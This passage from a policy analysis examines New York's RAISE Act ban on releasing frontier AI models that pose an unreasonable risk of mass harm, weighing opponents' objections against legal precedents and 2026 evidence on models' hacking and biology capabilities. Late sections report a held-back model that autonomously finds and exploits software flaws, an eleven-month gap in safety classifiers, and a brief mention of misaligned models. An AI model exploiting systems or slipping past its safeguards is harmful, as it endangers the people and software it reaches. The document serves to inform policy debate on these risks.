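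Bores and colleagues wrote that the agreement should not replace government action, but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could respond. They also wanted outsiders to be able to verify that companies were following the agreement.

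## The case against the prohibition

Most opponents of the RAISE Act objected to the whole bill rather than to the prohibition alone, sometimes in letters about drafts that still required outside audits. Critics such as the Reason Foundation objected to the undefined term "unreasonable risk", which California's SB 53 doesn't use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Tech:NYC, a lobbying group for New York's technology companies, welcomed a New York law once it resembled California's. Some trade associations and free-market groups didn't want states to regulate frontier models at all, so they had almost as much reason to oppose the amended act as the passed bill.

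### Opponents of any state law

In a May 12, 2025, letter to the legislature's leaders, R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), nine signatories argued that the state should enforce existing laws against harmful uses of AI and aim any new rules at specific misuse, not at the underlying models. The signatories included trade associations such as the Chamber of Progress and free-market groups such as TechFreedom. The American Innovators Network likewise argued in *Protect New York's Tech Economy* that New York's consumer protection, civil rights and criminal laws already covered AI.

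Encode, an AI safety group that supported the bill, replied that the state could regulate both developers and users. It agreed that prosecutors should charge anyone who uses AI to build a bioweapon, but said that by then it might be too late to prevent severe harm. This is a good answer for terrorism, since the threat of prison may not deter someone planning mass murder.

The R Street signatories also called the bill premature because nobody had shown that its benefits would exceed its costs. They noted that it exempted Empire AI, a computing project for the state's universities, and asked why legislators would exempt any model if models were inherently dangerous. The exemption is awkward in a law about risk because a dangerous model is just as dangerous if a university trains it, though legislators may have expected academic projects to pose little danger.

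The American Innovators Network warned that the bill would eventually cover every start-up, arguing that all of a company's research over its lifetime counted toward the $100 million threshold. In fact, only final training runs counted, so most start-ups would have stayed far below it. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported that the network, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backs, had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising.

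The White House's position was less absolute. President Trump's December 2025 order called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, in *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, thought a federal lawsuit against New York was likely even after Hochul's changes. But Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, noted that a leaked draft of the order had named California's SB 53 as an example of a burdensome law and the published version did not. They concluded that the two states' laws no longer seemed to be the administration's main targets.

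### The argument for uniform rules

A company usually offers the same model across the country. If New York bars a release that California allows, the company must withhold the model from New Yorkers, build a safer version for that state or abandon the release everywhere. A New York court could then effectively decide which models people in Ohio may use. The R Street signatories feared that New York would become a "de facto national regulator".

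Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) that a patchwork of state laws would divert developers' resources from safety. His alternative, which he calls "reverse federalism", is for large states to pass matching laws that together work as a national standard. He also wrote that states should not manage major national security risks or conduct highly technical reviews, because federal experts have more resources and access to classified systems.

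A supporter of the prohibition could answer that the two states' rules would not have contradicted each other, since a company could have obeyed both by following the stricter one. The ban itself required no extra forms, and most of the duplicated paperwork comes from differences that remain in the amended act, such as New York's 72-hour deadline and its registration requirement. The complaint about one state deciding for the others still stands, though states with large markets often influence products sold elsewhere.

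The sponsors agreed that a federal law would be better, but they didn't expect one soon. Gounardes told Transformer that Congress couldn't "legislate its way out of a paper bag these days", and Bores said that "the optimal version is one that exists".

Wanting uniform rules isn't a reason to prefer SB 53, since the rules would be just as uniform if California adopted New York's prohibition. SB 53 had the advantage of already being law, but Lapowsky writes in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* that copying it would be largely redundant because it already bound the same companies. One of her sources saw little difference between signing Hochul's first offer and vetoing the bill.

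Hochul seems to have found the argument persuasive. In September 2025 she said "it's hard when one state has a set of rules, another state does", according to *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, a post urging New Yorkers to defend the bill. When she signed it, Andrews reported, she praised the "unified benchmark" the two states had created. In her approval memorandum, however, she objected instead to a lack of specificity.

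On the day of the signing, Tech:NYC (2025) called the alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy." But during the negotiations, it had told lawmakers that it preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's, according to Lapowsky's sources. Hochul's first offer did not reflect those preferences.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI said

Anthropic criticized the bill after the legislature passed it in June 2025. Co-founder Jack Clark wrote on X that it was "overly broad/unclear in some of its key definitions", as quoted by the Reason Foundation. He also worried about the 72-hour deadline, the lack of a clear chance to correct a deficient safety plan, and large fines for minor violations by smaller companies. He preferred a single national rule and wanted state bills to stick to transparency.

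Clark didn't mention the ban, but a bill limited to transparency wouldn't have contained it. Bores called parts of the criticism misleading and responded that the bill covered only companies spending over $100 million on computing, that courts typically reserve maximum fines for severe violations, and that financial companies already report cyber incidents within 72 hours. He added that giving companies a right to fix violations first would make enforcement ineffective.

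In December 2025 Anthropic supported the version that Hochul and the sponsors had agreed on, even though it kept the 72-hour deadline. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* reports that Anthropic's head of external affairs, Sarah Heck, welcomed the enactment of "AI transparency legislation" in two of the largest states. That description fits the amended act much better than the bill Clark had criticized.

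OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a position on the bill as passed. When Hochul signed it, Lehane told The New York Times that OpenAI still preferred a federal standard, but he called the combination of New York and California "a big step in the right direction" (quoted by Andrews). In July 2026 he praised New York's law again, for showing that other states could adopt California's approach.

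In May 2026, Lehane said OpenAI's lobbyists had been particularly successful in shaping both laws through the governors, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026). Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said OpenAI had watered down New York's law, largely by pressing Hochul to align it with California's. Calvin is not neutral, as OpenAI had subpoenaed him over his work on SB 53, but Lehane's statement supports his account of how the company influenced the law. Hochul's office did not respond to Politico. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, the political committee that attacked Bores over the bill.

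OpenAI has supported some state rules that go beyond California's. In May 2026 it endorsed an Illinois bill requiring independent audits, which neither SB 53 nor the amended act requires. Lehane's list of what state laws should contain includes audits but no limit on how risky a release may be. He does, however, want the federal government to test advanced models and prevent harm before it occurs. OpenAI therefore accepts some preventive regulation, and its stated objection is to states setting such limits.

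### Which objections would also apply to SB 53

| Objection | The prohibition | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can't tell what is allowed | Yes | Much less, because they set their own limits |
| The attorney general has too much discretion | Yes | Much less |
| Courts will judge with hindsight | Yes | Little |
| Test results become evidence against the developer | Yes | Partly |
| Developers can't control open models | Yes | Little, because they may still release them |
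| State rules differ | Yes | Only where other states' laws depart from it |
| Computing power is a poor measure of danger | Yes | Yes |
| The law compels speech | No | Yes |

In *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, NetChoice's policy director, Hedger (2025), argued that requiring AI developers to describe how they would reduce the risk of critical harm raised a problem of compelled speech. He cited *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a 2024 case in which a federal appeals court found that California compelled speech by making companies give opinions about the potential harms of their websites.

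His argument would count at least as much against the frameworks that SB 53 requires developers to publish, but not against the ban, which didn't require anyone to write anything. A court that fully accepted the argument could have struck down the RAISE Act's disclosure duties and left the ban standing. Supporters of disclosure could reply that test results are facts about a product, although a framework also contains the developer's opinions about risk.

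The AI Alliance (2025) objected to the computing power threshold on behalf of developers of open models, arguing that smaller, more efficient models were already competing with the largest ones. The objection applies equally to both laws because both set the threshold at 10^26. Encode valued the cost threshold in New York's bill for exempting small companies, but that doesn't show that the covered models are the most dangerous ones.

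### Models that anyone can download

A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer filter dangerous requests or close suspicious users' accounts. The prohibition might therefore have barred one company from publishing its model's weights while allowing another to sell access to an equally capable model.

The AI Alliance called the bill a "de facto ban" on releasing large open models in New York. It predicted that providers would forbid New York companies to use their models, leaving them to pay for alternatives or use outdated ones. New York venture capitalists had raised a similar concern in a letter of May 29, 2025, printed in Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025). The signatories, including several partners at Union Square Ventures, asked legislators to reconsider the bill's audits and liability rules. The legislature dropped the audits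 two weeks later.

The computer industry association CCIA (2025) warned that developers would face "lawsuits for things they did not cause or intend". But only the attorney general could have sued under the bill, and the passed version excluded harm caused by outsiders if reasonable precautions could not have prevented or reduced it. The AI Alliance considered such tests too uncertain to rely on. Its worry was reasonable for open models, because the attorney general could have argued that withholding the weights was the obvious precaution.

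Encode replied that the bill contained nothing incompatible with open models. It noted that the cybersecurity rules covered only models within the developer's control and that the bill had no special rules on versions made by others. That answers the complaint about impossible duties after release, but not the objection to the ban, which would have forbidden publishing a model's weights if doing so created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. Supporters of the ban should acknowledge this restriction and defend it, as Bores did when he compared such models to weapons.

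### Evidence from careful testing

The passed bill required developers to keep detailed test results, which could have put the most careful developer at a disadvantage. Suppose one company runs forty tests on a model and finds three ways to make it give useful instructions for creating a pathogen. The company fixes two, judges the third unlikely to matter and releases the model. Another company runs five easy tests on a similar model and finds nothing. The attorney general would have much stronger evidence against the first company, so other companies might test less.

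The trade associations' letters didn't spell out this argument, but it is one of the better ones against the prohibition. Supporters can reply that the second company might have broken the bill's separate requirement for a detailed testing procedure. They can also reply that the company couldn't have defended itself by saying it didn't know, because the ban depended on the model's actual risk.

Neither reply fully solves the problem, because the attorney general would still have had to prove the risk, which is harder without good tests. The legislature could have limited the use of test records in court, much as many states protect hospitals' internal reviews of medical errors. But that would have removed some of the best evidence against a company that knowingly released a dangerous model.

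SB 53 has a milder version of the same problem, because victims might cite a developer's published risk summaries in a negligence case. But a developer does not violate SB 53 merely by getting an alarming result, so it has less reason to avoid finding one.

### Judging a release after a disaster

A company might release a model after honestly estimating a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone will use it to kill hundreds of people. If such an attack then happens, a judge might treat a sensible decision as a reckless one, because people who know how something ended tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Psychologists call this error hindsight bias. Companies that expect judges to make it would withhold some models whose benefits justify their risks.

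However, some of what looks like hindsight bias is sound reasoning. If a court initially thought the chance of an attack was equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100, it should be about 99% confident in the higher figure after an attack, because the attack was a hundred times more likely if that figure was right. But the court would be wrong to treat the attack as proof that the risk was high, since even low-risk releases will occasionally end in disaster.

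The prohibition increased the danger of hindsight bias because liability did not depend on what the developer believed. A company could have made the best possible estimate of the risk with the methods of the day and still lost in court. However, the attorney general could have sued before anyone was hurt, in which case no disaster would have distorted the court's judgment. Victims can still sue for negligence, so removing the prohibition did not fully protect companies from hindsight bias.

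### The attorney general's power to threaten

The Reason Foundation complained that officials would decide which risks were unreasonable "without further democratic oversight". A court would have had the final say, but a company about to launch a product might delay it or accept extra safeguards rather than fight an injunction for months. If companies usually gave in, New York's attorney general, an elected politician, would in practice set the standard without a judge ever ruling on it.

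Supporters could answer that this is true of many broad laws, and that large developers can afford to fight a weak case. Ranjit Singh of the research institute Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable", an issue with many laws.

The Reason Foundation also expected public comment during "agency rule making". That part of its criticism applies better to the amended act, because only that version lets an agency write rules.

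Under SB 53, a case usually depends on whether a company kept its promises or told the truth, so an official's view of acceptable risk matters less.

### No clear notice of what is allowed

Suppose a model helps scientists design vaccines but also raises a skilled biologist's chance of making a dangerous virus from 2% to 3%. The developer's lawyers would have to decide whether that extra percentage point is an unreasonable risk. The bill didn't specify whether the vaccines counted in the model's favor, or how many skilled biologists with bad intentions to assume. The developer could guess wrong and face a $10 million fine, or keep a valuable medical tool off the market to be safe. Hedger called such standards "perilously ambiguous" and argued that the uncertainty would deter innovation.

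Encode replied that "unreasonable risk" is well understood in existing law and that courts have applied it in many other fields. Courts do use similar words in negligence cases, but they can usually draw on earlier decisions and an industry's customs. There was little of either for frontier models in 2025. The standard would have given fair warning to a company whose own tests showed that novices could easily make a nerve agent, but much less guidance about the vaccine model.

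Encode also argued that detailed technical rules would quickly go out of date, and that industry would have opposed those too. The opponents' letters support this. Hedger wanted clearer standards, but the R Street signatories, who included NetChoice, complained that technological progress could make "fixed documentation criteria" obsolete. Legislators could have compromised by protecting any developer that followed a recognized testing standard, but in June 2025 there was no agreed standard for them to name.

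## What "unreasonable risk" would have meant in court

Encode was right that courts have long applied the term "unreasonable risk". The idea is central to ordinary negligence cases, and three federal laws on consumer products, vehicles and toxic chemicals use the phrase. But judges in those cases usually had help that the passed bill would not have given them, such as records of past injuries or an agency that had already studied the danger.

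### Negligence and the sinking of a barge

Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness, which roughly means exposing others to an unreasonable risk. Someone who drives past a school at 20 miles an hour might hit a child, but sensible drivers accept that small risk, though they would not accept the risk of driving past at 70.

Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge in New York, made the best-known attempt to state the test precisely in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (Hand 1947). The case concerned the loss of the Anna C, a barge loaded with flour. In January 1944, a tug's crew cast off a line in New York Harbor, and six barges drifted loose. A tanker's propeller made a hole in the Anna C. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because its attendant had gone ashore the evening before. The court had to decide whether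 the barge's owner was partly to blame for leaving it unattended.

Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break loose (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of taking adequate precautions (B). An owner who skips those precautions is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L. In other words, it is careless to skip a precaution when its burden is smaller than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

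Hand didn't put any numbers into his formula. He reasoned that accidents were more likely in a harbor crowded with wartime traffic, but that an attendant couldn't be kept aboard the barge all the time. He concluded only that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours in daylight. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Hand also said there was "no general rule" for when an attendant's absence made an owner liable.

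### Working the formula

Suppose a developer's new model has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing $20 billion in harm. The expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the harm, is $1 million. A $500,000 filter would remove 80% of the risk, preventing $800,000 of expected loss. Because the filter would prevent more expected loss than it costs, releasing the model without it would be careless.

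If the chance is only 1 in 200,000, the expected loss is $100,000 and the filter prevents just $80,000 of it, so the developer can reasonably do without the filter.

| Chance of a $20 billion harm | Expected loss | Expected loss the filter prevents | Worth $500,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | $1,000,000 | $800,000 | Yes |
| 1 in 32,000 | $625,000 | $500,000 | Break-even |
| 1 in 200,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 | No |

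Two honest experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten about a probability this small. Waiting wouldn't settle the disagreement, because there will probably be no disaster whichever expert is right.

A court could average the estimates. If it considers them equally likely to be right, the average chance is about 1 in 36,000, and the filter prevents $440,000 of expected loss, slightly less than it costs. If the court becomes 60% confident in the higher estimate, the filter prevents $512,000 of expected loss and is worth buying, so a modest change in the judge's opinion of an expert witness could decide the case.

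But the disagreement doesn't always matter. Both experts' estimates would justify buying a $20,000 filter, and neither would justify a $5 million one. The formula is most useful when a company has refused a cheap and effective safeguard, because the court then needs only a rough idea of the probability.

Keeping a model off the market is a much more expensive precaution than a filter. If the release is worth $200 million to the developer and its users, the chance of a $20 billion harm would have to be above 1 in 100 to justify giving it up. If a one-month delay would cost $10 million and let the developer eliminate the danger, the delay would be justified at any chance above 1 in 2,000. A court that followed the formula strictly would often have found it unreasonable to release a model without cheap safeguards or a short delay, but would rarely have found that a developer should never release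 the model.

### Where the formula strains

To apply the formula to deaths, a court has to assign each one a dollar value. The bill set its threshold for critical harm at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages, which suggests about $10 million per death. Federal agencies use similar figures when they weigh the costs and benefits of regulations. At that value, the $20 billion harm in the example could represent 2,000 deaths.

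Many people would object to treating a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing 2,000 people as equivalent to a guaranteed loss of $1 million. The formula also doesn't account for who gains and who loses. The developer saves the cost of the filter, while the people who might die may never have used the model or agreed to the risk.

Expected-loss estimates are unreliable for extreme harms. At the same price per death, a pandemic that killed 10 million people would be a $100 trillion loss. A 1 in 100 million chance of that pandemic would produce an expected loss of $1 million, while a 1 in 10 billion chance would produce one of only $10,000, and no test of a model could tell those two probabilities apart. A judge would probably ask for some concrete evidence of danger before calculating an expected loss, as courts have done in cases about consumer products.

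### Lawn mowers and formaldehyde

The stated purpose of the U.S. Congress' *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972) is to protect consumers against "unreasonable risk of injury", but the act doesn't define the phrase. According to the Consumer Federation of America's *The Consumer Product Safety Commission*, the act's legislative history describes a balancing test that weighs a product's performance and availability against how often and how badly it injures people. The Consumer Product Safety Commission is the first to apply the test, when it writes safety standards, and manufacturers can challenge those standards in court.

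Gee (1980), in *Southland Mower Company v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, reviewed a standard for walk-behind lawn mowers, whose blades injured about 77,000 Americans a year. His appeals court used a test much like Hand's, weighing the severity and likelihood of an injury against the burden the regulation would place on manufacturers and consumers. Gee also gave supporters of New York's ban a strong argument, writing that even "a very remote possibility" of an extremely severe injury could be an unreasonable risk if a standard would reduce it effectively without making the product much more expensive or less useful.

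But the court struck down part of the mower standard. The Commission wanted manufacturers to prove that an artificial foot couldn't reach the blade through the chute that throws out cut grass. In a study of 36 foot injuries, only one had happened at the chute. The court considered this too little evidence, because the Commission had to show a real risk and not a speculative one.

The court was more lenient about a strength test for the mowers' shields. The industry agreed that mowers needed rear shields, and a shield that falls off obviously protects nobody, so the Commission didn't need to count injuries from broken ones. A New York judge could have reasoned the same way about a safeguard against bioweapons that failed whenever a user rephrased a question. The attorney general would still have had to show that the model was dangerous enough to need the safeguard.

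In 1983 the same appeals court overturned the Commission's rule against a type of foam insulation containing formaldehyde. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1983), the court found that the Commission had not quantified the risk of irritation at the formaldehyde levels actually associated with the insulation, and that the data on cancer were too fragmentary and imprecise to assess the risk.

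AI developers would surely have cited these rulings against the attorney general. No frontier model had caused a critical harm when the New York legislature voted, so there were no injuries to count. But the federal judges were checking whether an agency had enough evidence for a regulation. A New York court hearing a case under the ban would have decided the facts itself and would not have had to demand the same kind of evidence.

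### Trucks and Cadillacs

The federal vehicle safety law of 1966 offers a closer parallel to the ban, because a court can decide for itself whether a risk is unreasonable. The law protects the public against "unreasonable risk of accidents" caused by the way vehicles are designed, built or perform. Under the procedure described in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (Leventhal, 1975), federal officials first decide that a vehicle has a safety defect and order the manufacturer to notify its owners. If the manufacturer refuses, the government can sue. The court then considers the question afresh, and the government has the burden of proof.

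That case concerned broken wheels on pickup trucks. General Motors blamed owners for overloading the trucks with campers. Leventhal's court held that breakages caused by foreseeable misuse still counted, but that GM could defend itself by proving the misuse was unforeseeable. New York's bill would have made the government's case harder to prove by requiring it to show that another person's misuse was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities.

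In *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), the D.C. Circuit considered a steering part in Cadillacs from 1959 and 1960. GM admitted that the part was defective but denied that the risk was unreasonable. It argued that the part broke only at low speeds, typically during parking. Its expert predicted that the roughly 40,000 cars still on the road would cause two more injuries, with less than a 1% chance of a death. The trial judge ruled for GM.

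The appeals court reversed that decision in a very short opinion. GM had sold six times as many replacement parts for these cars as for models from adjacent years, some parts had failed while people were driving, and a driver lost control of the car when the part broke. The majority held that these undisputed facts were enough to show an unreasonable risk.

The majority didn't use Hand's formula, but its result fits the formula better than it first appears to. Officials had urged GM to replace the parts for free, but their order only required the company to notify the owners of 40,000 cars, which is a small burden. A court asked to order the withdrawal of an AI model worth hundreds of millions of dollars would probably want stronger evidence.

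Leventhal, dissenting in part, wanted a new trial. He thought that a systematic failure in a vital part created a strong presumption of unreasonable risk, which the manufacturer could rebut with good data. He considered it fair to expect that data from GM, which could have collected it through its dealers. He also wrote that if the cars had been new, the government would not have had to wait and see how many people got hurt.

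Under the ban, the attorney general could have argued that safeguards were vital parts of a frontier model, as steering is of a car, and that tests showed they failed systematically. But the danger would have been harder to show than with failed steering. The developer could have argued that most users who got past its safeguards would do nothing harmful, and that the few who wanted to build a weapon would fail for other reasons.

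### Toxic chemicals and fluoride

The Toxic Substances Control Act shows that whether a risk counts as "unreasonable" can depend on whether costs are considered. The act, passed in 1976, lets the Environmental Protection Agency restrict chemicals that present an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. In an older account of how it reviewed new chemicals, the EPA said it considered the size of the risk, how far safeguards would limit it, and the benefits to industry and the public.

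In *Corrosion Proof Fittings* (1991), an appeals court struck down most of the EPA's ban on asbestos. The agency then used its power over existing chemicals less, according to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition*. Congress changed the test in 2016, and the U.S. Code (2019) now requires the agency to judge a chemical's risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". Costs matter only at the next stage, when the agency decides how to manage the risk, according to a presentation from the Society for Risk Analysis. Congress still didn't define "unreasonable risk", and the EPA listed relevant factors instead of defining it, according to the National Law Review.

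New York's bill did not require courts to ignore costs, so a judge would probably have weighed a model's benefits against its dangers, as in a negligence case. This would have helped the developer of the vaccine model described earlier, but the developer still would not have known how much extra risk the vaccines could justify.

The act also lets citizens go to court if the EPA refuses their request to regulate a chemical, and since 2016 the court has had to ignore costs too. In *Food & Water Watch, Inc. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), Judge Edward Chen of the Northern District of California had to decide whether adding fluoride to drinking water at the usual American level, 0.7 milligrams per liter, posed an unreasonable risk. E&E News' *Fluoride ruling pushes EPA for regulatory action* described the case as one of the first where a federal court had to interpret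 the act's phrase.

Chen found that fluoridation posed an unreasonable risk of lowering children's IQ, while stressing that he had not found with certainty that it was harmful. He borrowed five factors from the EPA's own practice:

- how severe the harm is
- how many people are exposed, how much and for how long
- whether those people are especially vulnerable
- how reliable the figures for hazard and exposure are
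- how strong the evidence is overall, including its uncertainties

He also used the agency's safety margins. One estimate that was generous to the EPA put the harmful level of fluoride at 4 milligrams per liter. The agency usually required exposure to be at least ten times lower than the harmful level, which gave a limit of 0.4 milligrams per liter, and American tap water exceeded that limit.

A safety margin makes uncertainty count against the product, whereas in the formaldehyde case it counted against the regulator. A New York judge could have reached opposite conclusions about the same AI model depending on which approach the judge followed, and the passed bill gave no indication of which to use.

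In *Food & Water Watch v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), three Ninth Circuit judges set aside Chen's ruling because he had taken over the case from the two sides. After the first trial, he put the case on hold to wait for new research, including a federal review that both sides had agreed not to use. He later held a second trial, although both sides had asked him to decide on the evidence from the first. The appeals judges sent the case back for a decision based on the first trial alone. Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water* calls the decision "important, but narrow", since the judges did not decide whether fluoridation poses an unreasonable risk.

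The decision does not bind New York's courts, but they also rely mainly on the parties for evidence. If both sides had presented poor tests of an AI model, the judge would ordinarily have had to choose between them instead of waiting for better science. Delay would have been a problem too. The fluoride case began in 2017 and was still undecided nine years later. Most AI models would be long obsolete by then.

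### Deciding without an agency

| Law | Who applies the standard first | What the court does | Do costs count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The court | Decides after someone is hurt | Yes |
| Consumer Product Safety Act | The Commission | Checks the evidence for its safety standards | Yes |
| Vehicle safety law | Federal safety officials | Decides afresh if the manufacturer refuses an order | Yes |
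| Toxic Substances Control Act since 2016 | The EPA | Reviews its rules, or decides afresh if it refuses a petition | Not in judging the risk |
| New York's passed bill | The court | Decides, possibly before anyone is hurt | Not stated, but probably |

The law firm A&O Shearman wrote in *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* that the meaning of "unreasonable risk" was a question for later regulation or litigation. But the passed bill didn't authorize any agency to write regulations, so courts would have had to decide it. The attorney general could have published guidance on which cases the office planned to bring, but that guidance would not have bound a judge.

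The Reason Foundation complained that the bill contained no examples, metrics or probability thresholds for an unreasonable risk. The federal laws also leave the phrase undefined, so the missing definition alone doesn't make the ban unworkable. The lack of an agency is a more serious objection.

Frazier (2025) put that objection well in *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act*. Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas and once clerked for the Montana Supreme Court, argued that state judges often lack continuing education in technical subjects such as AI. He said the first few decisions might rest on a misunderstanding of the technology, and later judges might feel obliged to follow them. He was discussing an earlier version of the bill, which contained the same ban.

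Judges regularly decide cases about medicine and engineering with the help of expert witnesses, so their lack of technical training would not have prevented them from ruling on AI models. But negligence law developed through an enormous number of accidents, many of them similar. Lawsuits over frontier models would have been rare, and a ruling on one model might have had little bearing on its successor. Courts could have taken many years to develop useful guidance.

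A developer could also have asked a court to strike down the ban as unconstitutionally vague. The developer would probably have lost, because courts tolerate vaguer wording in civil rules for businesses than in criminal laws. Even a law clear enough to be constitutional can leave companies unsure how it applies in difficult cases.

### What the attorney general would have had to prove

The party that brings a civil case ordinarily has to prove it, and nothing in the New York State Senate's text shifted that burden to the developer. The attorney general would have had to show that deploying the model more likely than not created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance of mass death could have been an unreasonable risk, so the attorney general would not have had to show that a disaster was likely.

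The burden of proof would have mattered most when the evidence was uncertain. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40% chance that the risk of mass death is 1 in 1,000, and a 60% chance that it is practically zero. The developer would argue that the state had failed to prove its case, because the model was more likely to be safe than not. The attorney general could answer that the evidence as a whole implied a 1 in 2,500 chance of mass death, and that this was still unreasonable. The bill's wording did not settle which argument was right.

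The bill's testing and record-keeping duties would have given the attorney general much of the evidence. To write its testing procedure, a developer would have had to decide in advance what it thought "unreasonable risk" meant. It would also have had to name senior staff responsible for compliance, whom the attorney general's lawyers could have questioned. The state's experts could have repeated the developer's tests from its records and checked the results.

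Suppose the records showed that 12 of 20 novices completed an important step toward making a pathogen with the model's help, compared with 2 of 20 without it, and the state's experts repeated the test with similar results. This would be strong evidence that the model helped novices complete that step, but it would not show how many people would try to make a pathogen or how many would complete the remaining steps. The attorney general would have needed other experts to estimate those numbers, and the developer would have brought its own experts to dispute them.

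The case would have been easier if the records also showed that the developer had rejected the $500,000 filter from the earlier example. Under Hand's formula, the attorney general would then have needed to show only that the chance of a $20 billion harm was above 1 in 32,000, rather than establish an exact probability.

The record-keeping duty had gaps. Developers had to record test information only "as and when reasonably possible", and only for tests used in assessments that the bill or their own protocol required. A worrying result from an engineer's informal experiment might therefore not have appeared in the official records.

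To keep a model off the market during a lawsuit, the attorney general would have needed a preliminary injunction. Courts ordinarily grant one only if the party requesting it is likely to win. The state would have had to show this early, possibly before it obtained the developer's test results.

The manufacturer of a new drug has to prove that the drug is safe and effective, so one with inconclusive trials stays off the market. Under the passed bill, an AI model with inconclusive tests could normally have gone on sale and stayed on the market unless the attorney general proved that its risk was unreasonable.

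## Whether the risk could be judged before deployment

The prohibition applied before anyone was hurt, so it could work only if developers, the attorney general and ultimately a judge could tell in advance whether a model's risk was unreasonable. They would have had to determine what the model could do, how likely serious harm was with the developer's safeguards in place, and whether that likelihood was unreasonable given the model's benefits.

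Suppose a test shows that a model can break into a hospital's computer network without human help. The chance that the model will cause 100 deaths also depends on how many customers would try such an attack and how often the developer's filters would stop them. Even if every expert put that chance at 1 in 5,000, they could disagree about whether to accept it for a model that also helps hospitals repair their software.

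Developers and outside evaluators published a lot of evidence about frontier models in 2026. A court applying the prohibition would have had to rely on evidence of this kind.

### The model Anthropic held back

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company gave access for defensive use to launch partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. Anthropic wrote in the system card that the model could find and exploit such flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself, and that broad access could help attackers as well as defenders.

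The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had models attempt a 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16.

A court would have learned from this that the model was unusually good at hacking, but not how it would do against a well-defended company. It would have learned much less about the likelihood of harm. In the system card, Anthropic concluded that four kinds of catastrophic risk remained low. Two concerned chemical and biological weapons, one misaligned models (models that act against their developer's intentions), and one automated research. The four did not include criminals using the model to hack, which was the danger that led Anthropic to restrict it. Anthropic also said that its Responsible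 Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risk, had not required the restriction. Its managers apparently based the decision on what the model could do, without publishing an estimate of how much harm a general release would cause.

Under the passed bill, even the limited release would have been a deployment, but probably a lawful one, since a few dozen known organizations were using the model to fix software. Anthropic's decision would have been more useful to the attorney general in a case against a competitor that had offered an equally capable model to everyone. She could have cited Anthropic's caution as an example of what a careful developer does.

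The competitor might have answered that the restriction was marketing. InfoQ (2026) described a Reddit discussion of that possibility, where commenters recalled that OpenAI had once withheld GPT-2, a far weaker model, over safety concerns. The software developer Simon Willison took the danger more seriously in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz predicted "chaos" if anyone with a credit card could use the model. These early opinions relied heavily on Anthropic's own account, so a judge would have wanted to see the tests behind it.

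### The same model with safeguards

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 only to vetted partners in cybersecurity and biology. The newsletter Natural 20 reported that these were two configurations of the same model. Fable 5 had extra safeguards, including a system that passed some requests to a weaker model.

A test of the underlying model's abilities would therefore have given a court the same result for both products, so any difference in their legality would have depended on who had access and how well the safeguards worked.

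Outsiders had little evidence about the safeguards, and Anthropic itself had missed a problem with them. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, the company disclosed in August an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. It then raised its rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low".

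The gap is a problem for the idea that a court could judge safeguards before a release. The record-keeping duty in the bill as passed would have let the state's experts repeat a developer's tests, but repeating tests that had missed a gap would probably not have revealed it. To find it, the experts would have had to design their own tests.

### A trial with 153 novices

Most evidence about AI and biological weapons comes from written questions, which can't show whether a beginner could do the work in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that tested this. In the trial, 77 people had access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while another 76 had only the internet. Nobody had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight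 weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that modeled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

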